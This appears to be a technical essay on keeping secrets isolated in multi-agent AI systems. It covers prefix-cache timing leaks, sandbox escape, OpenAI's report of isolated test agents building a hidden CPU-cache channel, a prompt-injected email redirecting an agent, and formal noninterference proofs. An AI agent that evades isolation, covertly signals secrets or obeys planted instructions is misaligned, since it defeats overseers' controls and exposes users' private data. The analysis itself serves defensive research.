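A cache hit can reveal something even when the cached text isn't secret. In *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), a simulated user asked questions of a system that looked up passages from Wikipedia articles and added them to the prompt. An attacker who knew when the user asked had to pick which of four passages the system had retrieved first. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an otherwise idle machine and 85% at half load, compared with 25% by guessing. If the records subagent looks up a public leaflet on epilepsy, the text is harmless, but the decision to fetch it depends on the diagnosis, which makes this an implicit flow.

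The shop's payment key is safe from this particular leak. It never enters a prompt, so no prefix cache contains it.

### How strong the signal is

On real hardware, Addagada measured 32.8 ms for a hit and 149.6 ms for a miss, using a model with 7 billion parameters and a shared opening of 2,119 tokens. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, compared models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found four things that change the gap:

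| Change | Effect on the signal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Longer shared opening | Stronger | A hit skips more work |
| Larger model | Stronger | Each skipped token would have taken longer |
| More requests per second | Weaker | Time spent waiting in the queue hides the difference |
| Faster graphics processor (GPU) | Weaker | A miss takes less time |

With the smallest model, cache hits and misses took almost the same time. At high request rates, the researchers could hardly tell them apart with any model.

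An automatic detector flagged personal details in 19–27% of prompts in three sets of conversations, and in 76% of prompts in a dataset for training models to follow instructions. The detector's criteria are broad, and it would flag a request to summarize an article about Barack Obama's visit to Berlin. An attack using a small language model recovered the details in 23–53% of the flagged prompts, depending on the dataset.

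The finding about load is reassuring only if the observer times the reply to his own guess. *Where the Savings Go* shows that a cache hit also speeds up other requests. A model service queues requests and, under the usual scheduling, never idles while work is waiting. When one request skips some work, the requests behind it finish sooner. In a test on an idle machine, a hit of 1,024 tokens made each of the 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 ms earlier. Each request gained the full saving, so together they waited about 1.1 seconds less.

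An observer with other requests in the queue can therefore learn about the hit from those, even if the service disguises the reply to his guess. Sun and Xiao measure the observer's advantage, which is how often he answers "cached" when the text is in the cache minus how often he gives that answer when it isn't. An advantage of zero is no better than guessing, and one means he is always right. With replayed traffic from other users at a quarter and half of the machine's capacity, the reply to the guess gave an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19 for a text of 1,024 tokens, while the other requests gave 0.98 or more. At three quarters of capacity, their advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, mainly because the cache had often dropped the victim's text by then.

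These figures are high, but an observer who tries many unlikely guesses will still often be wrong. From the false alarms they recorded, Sun and Xiao calculate that if one candidate in 100 is in the cache, a positive answer is right at least 62% of the time. If only one in 1,000 is, that minimum drops to 14%.

Their experiments used laboratory machines, and commercial services seem to behave differently. For *Isonomy*, the same two researchers sent Anthropic, OpenAI and Google requests with either a very long prompt or a short one. The delay of each request revealed whether its own prompt was long or short, with advantages of 0.997, 0.793 and 0.992 respectively. The delays of requests sent just afterwards gave advantages of −0.004, −0.010 and −0.010, indistinguishable from guessing. The researchers estimate that these later requests could reveal a cache hit with an advantage of at most 0.074.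 They tested one small model at each company, so the result may not apply to every model or route through these services.

### Who shares a cache with whom

After an audit found that 7 of 17 commercial services shared cached text between users, providers restricted sharing to a single account or part of one. According to Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI separates caches by organisation, Anthropic by workspace, Amazon by account and Google by project. A stranger with his own account at one of these services can't use the cache to check what the clinic sent. By default, vLLM doesn't separate users, so anyone who runs it for several customers has to turn separation on.

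Account boundaries can protect a clinic from strangers, but they don't isolate its own agents from each other if those agents share an account, as the records subagent and the booking agent probably do. Resellers have a similar problem when they serve many customers through one account. A stolen access key also becomes more harmful, since its holder could check what the owner has been sending as well as run up charges. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao argue that permission to send and pay for requests shouldn't include the ability to learn about other requests on the account, which is an application of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege.

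### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence gives each user a separate cache. The service mixes a salt, a value specific to that user, into the first hash:

h₀ = H(salt, tokens₀)

Each hash depends on the one before it, so this changes all of them, and one user's hashes never match another's. The drawback is repeated work, because prompts from different users often begin the same way. Pennas and colleagues cite a finding that up to 30% of requests share an opening with another user's.

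Separate caches would remove almost no useful sharing for the clinic, because its agents have different instructions and their prompts rarely begin the same way. If the clinic uses Anthropic's service, it could put the two agents in separate workspaces. If it runs vLLM itself, it can set a salt for each request.

Addagada proposes adding the salt only where prompts begin to differ, so that users still share a common introduction. For 2,000 shared tokens followed by 119 private ones, Addagada estimates that this keeps 93% of the benefit. The estimate comes from a calculation rather than a test of the design, and it assumes that someone has correctly marked where the private text starts. An observer could still tell that someone had used the shared introduction, which matters if only epilepsy patients get that form.

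CacheSolidarity lets users share cached text by default and records the user who first sent each piece as its owner. When a second user reuses a piece, the system allows it but flags the piece, and from then on only the owner can reuse the text that follows. In the clinic's case, two customers who send the same form get it from the cache, but later customers can't continue past the flag into either one's patient details.

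Pennas and colleagues say their system doesn't protect a secret in the first stored piece of a prompt, because there is nothing before it to flag, and doesn't stop an attacker whose first guess is right. They found secrets in the first piece of 0.01–1.35% of prompts, and a small language model guessed right on the first try in 1.5–5.0%. An attacker with a list of the clinic's patients would presumably guess right more often.

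The gap for first guesses is serious if the attacker only wants to confirm something, because only his first guess gives him any information. Sun and Xiao tested CacheSolidarity for *Where the Savings Go* and detected the first reuse with an advantage of 0.98. The flags also leaked, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98, because a flag set by the victim's request changes how much of a later prompt the system reuses. CacheSolidarity can also switch off its protection under heavy load, when hits and misses take about the same time. The results on queued requests suggest this is unsafe, because other requests may still reveal the hit.

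An attacker reconstructing an unknown text has to try many continuations of a given opening, while an ordinary user tries only a few. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) therefore counts the new continuations that follow each sensitive opening. Past a limit, it delays replies so that cache hits look like misses. It shifts the whole reply by the same amount so that the later words don't arrive in a burst, and the GPU handles other requests in the meantime. Legitimate users of that opening also get slow replies until the count decays.

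Mirage openly allows the guesses made before it reaches the limit. It can make reconstruction impractical, but an observer who wants to confirm one diagnosis will never trigger it.

Isonomy protects the first guess as well. It treats each request as isolated unless the user chooses to share, but still keeps one cache for all requests. When a request gets a hit on text from outside its group, the service holds the reply until it would have been ready after a miss. That time is hard to work out because the service never does the work a miss would require. The service also tends to send a request to whichever machine already has the text, where the queue may be longer or shorter, so Isonomy first works out which machine would have received the request without the hit.

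It then has two ways to time the reply. One predicts how long the skipped work would have taken and adds a random margin to cover prediction errors. The other reserves a slot in the schedule for the skipped work and runs waiting requests in it. The reply leaves when the slot ends, so the delay comes from real work of the same size.

| Defence | Reported performance | What an observer may still learn |
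|---|---|---|
| Separate caches per account | 94.5% of the throughput of full sharing, in the tests of Isonomy | What other users of the same account sent |
| CacheSolidarity | Up to 70% more reuse and 30% less delay than separate caches per user | Whether a first guess is right |
| Mirage | Up to 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches | The results of guesses made before the limit |
| Isonomy, predicting the time | 98.4% of the throughput of full sharing, with up to 0.25 seconds added to the slowest tenth of waits | Possibly something from the timing of other requests |

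The figures come from different workloads and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the four. In the security tests of Isonomy, the attacker's estimated advantage was at most 0.07, compared with up to 0.98 without protection. An estimate of 0.07 is within the range expected from chance alone at the sample size used.

### Why a visible benefit is also a signal

Mirage and Isonomy are both designed to hide cache hits while keeping the benefit of a shared cache. *Where the Savings Go* proves a limit on this, using noninterference as its standard. Noninterference requires that everything a customer observes be equally likely whether or not someone else has already sent the same text. This covers the timing, content and billing of all later requests, and any refusals.

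An attacker in this setting is an ordinary customer who stays within the usual limits on the number of requests. If a service meets this standard exactly, its guarantee must cover anything such a customer can observe, including reply speed. Sharing therefore can't give an honest customer faster replies on average when others have sent the same text, because an attacker could observe the same difference.

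If the service allows some leakage, customers can gain a little. Let ε be the most that a customer's observations may change (in statistical distance) when one other account's copy of a text gives way to fresh text. Suppose k other accounts have the text. Replace their copies one at a time. After k steps nobody else has it, and the customer's observations have changed by at most kε. If waiting times lie within a range R, then the average time the customer saves because others sent this text satisfies:

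time saved ≤ R · k · ε

With waits of at most 1,000 ms, five other accounts and ε = 0.01, sharing that text can save the customer at most 50 ms on average. At ε = 0, it saves nothing under any design. The proof makes no assumption about how the service uses customers' identities. It does not settle whether a service could pass the benefit to customers who send more than an attacker can.

The provider can still save energy by sharing work between customers. Sun and Xiao describe a design with zero leakage for a single machine. The service calculates the schedule it would have followed without sharing, skips the repeated work, and releases each reply at its scheduled time. The GPU saves energy by sitting idle in the gaps.

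Even this slows the service down, because it doesn't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken and has to wait as long as a safe upper estimate. It must do so in every step that might contain a hit, since pausing only after real hits would reveal them. The total delay therefore grows with time rather than with the number of hits. In an illustration with a busy machine, the pauses cancel the time saved by one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds, depending on how accurate the estimate is, and then continue to add up.

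Random delays don't work well, although they seem to add less overhead. In Addagada's simulation, random noise of about 20 ms stopped an attack. But on Sun and Xiao's machine under load, the observer kept an advantage above 0.98 despite the same noise, because he could combine the timing of several requests. To reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle machine, the service would have to delay each reply by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the size of the cache hit.

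The theorem also applies to Isonomy. The GPU time that Isonomy saves lets other customers' requests start sooner, so their timing carries some signal. Isonomy depends on the measurements showing that nobody could read this signal on the commercial services tested, and its designers require a service to pass the same test before relying on it. A small cluster that the clinic runs itself might well fail the test.

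Sun and Xiao recommend separate caches for groups that don't trust each other, and think providers should describe any wider sharing as a choice to leak information. Separate caches are the sound default for a developer who relies on isolation, because all the alternatives require judging what an attacker can observe.

### Lengths, guesses and leftovers

The prefix cache is one of several places where a model service leaks information beyond the text it returns. *Where the Savings Go* cites attacks on some of the others.

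Encryption hides the words of a reply but not the amount of data sent. Many services send a reply piece by piece as the model writes it, so someone watching the network, even without an account on the service, can see the size of each piece and estimate the lengths of the words. The service can hide more by sending words in larger batches, which slows the reply, or by padding each piece to a fixed size, which makes the reply larger.

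Speculative decoding speeds up text generation by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks together. The reply advances several tokens at once if the draft is good, and more slowly if not. Its timing therefore depends on how predictable the text is, which can help an observer tell one kind of answer from another.

Services also process several users' requests in one batch. In some models that divide the work among specialised parts, each part has a limited number of places for tokens from the batch, so one user's text can affect another's output. An attacker has used this to read another user's prompt, but needed full knowledge of the model and control over the victim's batch, which ordinary customers don't have.

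A GPU's memory may also hold data from the previous program if nothing has cleared it. Another customer's program that reads that memory gets the data directly, without having to infer it from timing. Clearing memory between customers prevents this.

In most of these cases, the observer is an outsider and the isolated component plays no part in the leak. Even if the clinic keeps the diagnosis entirely from its booking agent, an outsider can still infer it from the records subagent's encrypted replies.

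### When the machine doesn't match the diagram

How well a sandbox isolates code depends on what it shares with its surroundings. According to the technology news site The Stack, containers, a common kind of sandbox, share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. A flaw in the kernel can let code in the container reach the host. Small virtual machines have their own kernels, and the hardware helps to separate them from the host, so an attacker has more to break through.

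Even a virtual machine has to exchange something with the host to be useful. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) lists the usual needs: someone has to see the agent's screen, move files in and out, and give it some network access. The security firm writes that for a long time the answer to whether an agent could escape by these routes was "no, absolutely not", but as the title indicates, it no longer thinks so. A developer who put a capable agent in a virtual machine two years ago relied on the limits of agents' abilities as well as on the software, and those limits have since changed.

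An agent that escapes its sandbox may be able to obtain a key that was never inside it. Docker's local sandboxes keep the real key on the user's computer, so code that escaped would be running on the machine that holds it. The code might still have to get past the password store, but the key's safety would then depend on the agent's abilities, which the sandbox was supposed to make irrelevant. A credential proxy on a different physical machine gives better protection, because the attacker then has to break into a second system.

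Components can communicate through channels that a system diagram doesn't show, without escaping their environments. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that agents it had meant to keep separate had communicated through a shared service for software packages, at first without exploiting any vulnerability. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, a report on OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, test agents in separate virtual machines, when asked to, exchanged secrets through the hardware they shared.

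An accurate diagram of the package service case could still have been misleading, because it would have shown no line between the agents, only a line from each to the same service. Anything that one component can change and another can observe connects the two, whatever its purpose. To check whether the booking agent is isolated from the records subagent, the clinic has to list everything both use, including package stores, caches, queues and log services, and determine whether one agent's use of each can affect what the other sees.

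That list must also include hardware. The virtual machines in the hardware test had no permitted network link or shared files, so a developer checking for either would have found nothing to remove. According to Tom's Hardware, network monitoring wouldn't detect such an exchange either. If a secret is valuable enough to justify the expense, the component that holds it can run on a separate physical machine from any component that must not learn it. The components would then no longer share a processor, but they could still share a package service or model account.

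In both cases, the receiving agents got the information by a route that the design didn't intend, so neither case shows a component disclosing a value it never received. The proof's premise that the running machine behaves as the diagram shows therefore requires much more than correct code. For the proof to apply, a component's input has to include everything it can measure, and nobody has a complete list of what a capable agent can measure on a modern computer.

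Some secrets depend on this premise more than others. A covert channel needs a component that deliberately sends the secret. The shop's key is held by a credential proxy, which doesn't follow instructions in outsiders' text, so an attacker would first have to break into the proxy or rely on what it leaks by accident. The clinic's diagnosis is in a model's context window. If that model also reads text from outsiders, a prompt injection could make it the sender, and the booking agent's isolation would then depend on all the hardware and software it shares with the model.

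## What tests and proofs of isolation establish

The clinic can't list everything its booking agent could measure, so it will want evidence from the finished system. Suppose an engineer reads the complete log of one booking and finds nothing about epilepsy. The agent asked a taxi company to collect the patient at 8:45. It might have asked for 9:00 if she had a different diagnosis, but the engineer can't tell from this log, because noninterference depends on how this run compares with others that never took place.

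### Why one clean run proves little

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) makes this point precise. It treats a system as the set of all its possible traces, where a trace is the record of one run. Some rules, which the paper calls trace properties, apply to each trace separately. One example is that a program may not write to the network after reading a file. The log of a run shows whether that run broke the rule, and the system obeys the rule if every run does.

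Noninterference is a property of a system's whole set of possible runs (a hyperproperty), not of individual runs (a trace property), because whether one run is acceptable depends on which others are possible. A single run can still reveal a leak, for instance if a long random key appears in the output, but it can't rule one out.

The difference also matters when engineers turn a design into code. If a design satisfies a trace property, so does any program that produces only runs the design permits. This isn't true of every hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, with no rule for choosing among them. The design satisfies the requirement that the set of possible outputs be the same whatever the secret bit is. A program that always outputs the secret bit follows this design but leaks the secret. The clinic's system would have the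 same kind of leak if its design allowed appointments to appear in any order and the code sorted them by severity of diagnosis.

### Changing only the secret

For the booking agent, a test of noninterference could go as follows:

1. The tester makes two versions of a patient's file that differ only in the diagnosis.
2. Before every run, he restores the same starting state, including memory, files and caches, and he keeps the model version, settings and request the same.
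3. He runs both versions many times, alternating between them so that changes in server load affect both equally.
4. He records everything an observer could see: the text, its length, the tool calls and their order, any errors, and how long each step took.
5. He compares the two sets of records.

For a yes/no event, such as whether the agent called a particular tool, the tester compares how often it happened under each diagnosis. For delays, the tester can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the shares of runs under each diagnosis that had finished by the same time. For text, the tester can train a small model on some of the outputs to predict the diagnosis used in each run, then check whether it beats chance on the remaining outputs.

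Small differences take many runs to detect. Suppose the agent calls a tool in 10% of runs with one diagnosis and 15% with the other. With 200 runs of each, chance typically moves the difference by about 3 percentage points, so the tester could easily miss the real 5-point gap. With 1,000 runs of each, chance moves it by about 1.5 points. A tester who checks 20 features at the usual 5% threshold should also expect about one false alarm even if nothing leaks. Any finding therefore has to be confirmed on new runs.

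When a test finds no difference in the agent's behavior, that result applies only to the secrets the tester compared. The agent may behave the same way whether the patient has epilepsy or migraine, but differently when the patient has diabetes.

### The arithmetic of clean results

Many testers use a simpler method. They plant a secret, run the system n times and count the leaks. If each run leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no leak at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

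p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n.

| Runs without a leak | 95% upper bound on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After one clean run, the tester can rule out only leak rates above 95%. Even 300 clean runs are compatible with a leak rate of 1%, or 100 leaks in 10,000 bookings.

The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every leak. If he catches only a fraction d, he has to divide the bound by d. In the simulation by Ma and colleagues, a search for planted strings caught 32 of 70 disclosures. At that detection rate, 300 clean runs would give a bound of about 2.2%.

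An attacker can defeat the bound even if the search is perfect, because the leak rate is an average over the inputs in the test. Let D(x) be how often input x occurs and ℓ(x) the chance that it causes a leak:

p = Σ D(x) · ℓ(x)

Suppose one phrasing in a million always makes the agent reveal the diagnosis. A test with 300 ordinary requests has a 0.03% chance of including that phrasing, so it will almost certainly show no leaks. The 1% bound is correct for ordinary requests, but an attacker who discovers the phrasing will use it in every request, and the leak rate will be 100%.

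The formula doesn't apply to probes chosen by hand either. The Corvic researchers scored 16 probes of their credential vault and found no leak, but this doesn't show that the leak rate is at most 17%. That bound requires 16 independent draws from the same population of runs, and the researchers instead chose 16 different routes to test. A well-chosen probe can reveal more than thousands of ordinary requests because it targets a likely fault. But such probes don't give a leak rate, because nobody knows which routes they missed.

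### An audit of cache isolation at a gateway

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) compared runs in this way to test OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards its customers' requests to many model providers. Providers keep a separate prefix cache for each account or organisation, but OpenRouter uses its own credentials by default, so a provider may treat all of OpenRouter's customers as one account. The secret in this test is whether another customer has recently sent a particular text.

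Fahey tested one model each at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. In each round, the tester first sent a new prompt of 4,096 random tokens to measure the delay without a cache hit. A simulated victim then sent a different random prompt. Finally, the tester sent a prompt that began with the victim's first 3,891 tokens. Fahey ran 250 rounds for each combination of provider, route and accounts, about 9,000 requests in all.

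There were two ways to detect a hit. One was to compare the delays with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, counting a difference only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests (p < 10⁻⁸). The other was to read the number of cached tokens that some providers report with each reply. The results for a victim and tester with separate accounts were:

| Provider | Direct connection | OpenRouter, default | OpenRouter, customers' own provider keys |
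|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Hits in 100% of replies that gave a count | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Delays differed (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁵) | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Hits in 4.8% of requests | No sharing found |

The OpenAI figure falls short of Fahey's criterion, which required hits in more than half of the requests, but it is still good evidence of sharing. Nobody sends the same 3,891 random tokens by coincidence, so even a few hits show that text crossed between accounts.

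The results showing no sharing are less certain. Through OpenRouter's default route, the timing test failed to detect the sharing at Groq (p ≈ 0.002), although the reported counts showed cache hits throughout. A threshold strict enough to prevent false alarms can thus miss complete sharing. With a direct connection to Groq, the delays for separate accounts also differed somewhat (p ≈ 0.008), which would be significant at the usual 5% threshold, but this may be noise because Groq reported no hits there. The result showing no sharing over direct connections to Fireworks is more convincing, because the same timing test did detect caching within a single account.

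One flaw in the comparison is that a victim's request came just before each probe but not before each baseline request. A stricter version would have the victim send an unrelated text just before each baseline request, so that the two conditions differed only in the secret.

The providers' isolation worked as they described it, but it relied on each account belonging to one customer, which wasn't true when requests came through the gateway. An OpenRouter customer who tested only the provider would have found that isolation worked, but that result wouldn't have applied to their own requests. Fahey recommends that customers use their own provider keys, and that providers separate caches by an identifier the gateway sends for each of its users. The tests ended in December 2025, so OpenRouter may have changed its setup since.

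### A theorem about programs that call models

Unlike tests, a proof can cover every input. Garby and colleagues prove noninterference for a small programming language in which a program can prompt a model, continue the conversation in a temporary copy, or clear the conversation. Every value has a label, as does the conversation. The proof treats the model as an unknown function from the conversation so far to a reply, so the result holds regardless of how the model was trained or what it replies.

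Let e₀ and e₁ be two programs that differ only in data an observer may not read. Suppose they finish with results V₀ and V₁ and conversations C₀ and C₁. If ∼ means "looks the same to this observer", the theorem is:

if e₀ ∼ e₁, then V₀ ∼ V₁ and C₀ ∼ C₁

The researchers demonstrated what this adds to a test by applying the same theorem to trust, with "untrusted" in place of "secret". In their example, a user asked an agent to send a meeting reminder to the sender of the last email she received, but that email contained a planted instruction to send a cancellation instead. An ordinary agent sent the cancellation. A second agent, which wrote its program before reading the email, sent the reminder.

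The second agent's success shows only that nothing went wrong in one run. Its email tool accepted only a trusted subject and body, so the theorem also guarantees that no other text in the email could have changed the subject or body in that program. The tool didn't check the recipient's address, which came from the email, so an attacker might still have redirected the reminder.

The theorem is "termination-insensitive", which means that it compares only runs that finish. The researchers illustrate the gap with a program like this:

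```
tell the model: "x is 0"
if secret: tell the model: "x is 1"
ask the model for x
```

Labels alone don't make this safe. If the secret is true, the program sends the middle message and the conversation becomes secret. If it is false, the program skips that message, the conversation stays public, and anyone may read the answer "0", which reveals that the secret is false. The language therefore stops the program when it tries to send the middle message. The program then fails if the secret is true and finishes if it is false, so anyone who can see whether it failed still learns the secret. The theorem doesn't cover this pair of runs, because one of them never finishes.

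A program can also leak information by checking labels. Suppose staff may read patient files, except that files with certain diagnoses contain a part that only doctors may read. A program that checks for this part and acts on the result reveals whether the patient has one of those diagnoses. The theorem therefore holds only for programs that never check labels, programs that use a single label besides "public", and programs in which a failed check stops execution or the result of a check gets its own label.

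The original version of the proof, from February 2026, assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same conversation. The probabilistic result described earlier removes this assumption. The February version also assumes that all data is in the program from the start, whereas real agents fetch much of it through tools, and it ignores side channels. The theorem concerns the language's rules and doesn't establish that the researchers' interpreter, about 4,000 lines of Python written with Claude Code, follows them.

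### Verified kernels and hypervisors

Researchers have extended such proofs to actual operating-system code. The seL4 microkernel, a very small operating-system core, can divide a computer into partitions that communicate only as its configuration allows. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for the microkernel's 8,830 lines of C, and a computer checked every step of the proof.

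The seL4 team proved isolation for an abstract specification, then used an earlier proof that the C code does only what the specification permits. This step can fail if the specification leaves a choice open and the code uses a secret to settle it, as in Clarkson and Schneider's example of the secret bit. The team therefore had to remove every open choice whose outcome a user's program could observe, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

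The work exposed channels that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last capability for it disappears, so a partition that deleted its own capability could find out whether another partition still had one. The team closed this channel by requiring a spare capability that no partition can delete. A tester would have had to think of this channel before testing for it.

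AWS, Amazon's cloud division, now runs software with a similar proof in production. Its Nitro Isolation Engine keeps customers' virtual machines apart and is part of the hypervisor, the program that runs those machines. Chong, Dockins and colleagues prove that each virtual machine's state stays hidden from the others, except for information the system is designed to release. Their models and proofs run to about 330,000 lines, up from the 260,000 that Mulligan (2025) announced in *Nitro Isolation Engine* in December 2025. The engine became generally available in 2026, and InfoQ (2026) reports that no major public cloud had previously offered formally verified isolation of this kind.

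| | seL4 | Nitro Isolation Engine |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | The kernel's C code | Mainly the operations that start, run and shut down virtual machines |
| What it assumes is correct | Compiler, hardware, assembly code and start-up code | Compiler and hardware, among other things |
| What it leaves out | Precise timing, shared caches, and devices that access memory directly | Device management and some handling of interrupts and faults |

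Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* does not list timing among the properties proved. AWS reduces processor side channels by other means. Most virtual machines have their own processor cores for as long as they exist, according to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*. The seL4 proof would still hold if two agents exchanged secrets through a shared processor cache, as OpenAI's test agents did.

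Murray and colleagues note that published security proofs fail in three ways: the proof is invalid, its assumptions are unrealistic, or the property is weaker than people thought. Checking proofs by computer almost eliminates invalid ones, but people still have to judge the assumptions and the property. A hypervisor's verification is strong evidence that code in an agent's sandbox can't read another virtual machine's memory, but it provides no evidence about data that enters the sandbox with permission, such as a reply from the credential proxy that repeats the key.

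### Whether a deterministic boundary is enough

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that ordinary code outside the model must enforce what an agent may do, and that such enforcement is sufficient for authorization. A model receives its instructions and any outside text in one stream, and an attacker can imitate whatever marks the real instructions. Bhattarai and Vu conclude that training alone can't guarantee a model will keep the two apart. Their theorem states that some text will fool the model "with non-zero probability".

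That conclusion is weak on its own. A random 16-character key could also be guessed, and people accept the risk because it is tiny. Unlike the chance of guessing a key, though, the success rate of the best attack on a model can't be calculated.

In one design, the model can only propose actions from a fixed list, and ordinary code checks each action against the policy and the data's labels before running it. A proof shows that if the check is correct and every action passes through it, no output from the model can cause a forbidden action. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but meeting the conditions is hard. The policy must also forbid the right actions. The upload in the Claude Cowork incident went to a permitted destination, so a check with the same policy would have allowed it.

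Bhattarai and Vu accordingly limit their claim to tools that the check controls and channels that have labels. The claim does not cover harm done through permitted actions, and they don't claim that the design can remove every secret from free text. They set targets for a working system, such as a loss of less than 10% in task success, but report no measurements.

Christodorescu and colleagues seem to disagree, since they call tracking information through a model an open challenge. In their example, a coding agent needs a key to upload a finished program. Access control can determine whether the agent gets the key, but the developer also needs to know that the key goes nowhere else. That requires tracking the key through the model, and so far a tracker can only combine the labels of everything the model reads.

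The two positions are compatible, as the blocked lunch invitation from Alex's agent to Marco shows. By Bhattarai and Vu's standard, the system worked, because no forbidden information got out. But the invitation contained no sales figures, and blocking harmless work like this is the problem Christodorescu and colleagues consider unsolved. When Costa and colleagues enforced one label for the whole context window, the amount of harmless work blocked was far above the 10% target.

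The two groups differ more over where the policy comes from. Bhattarai and Vu's check enforces rules that people have written, and they regard a fixed list of actions as an advantage. Christodorescu and colleagues object that an agent learns its task from a user's sentence, so nobody has already written a policy for that task. Bhattarai and Vu concede that the check is hard to design and accept that it will sometimes block legitimate actions.

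An isolated component avoids the problem of tracking information through a model. If everything the booking agent reads is correctly labelled public, the combined label of its context window is also public, and its emails pass the check. The records subagent still has this problem, because it has read the diagnosis and has to write to the other agents.
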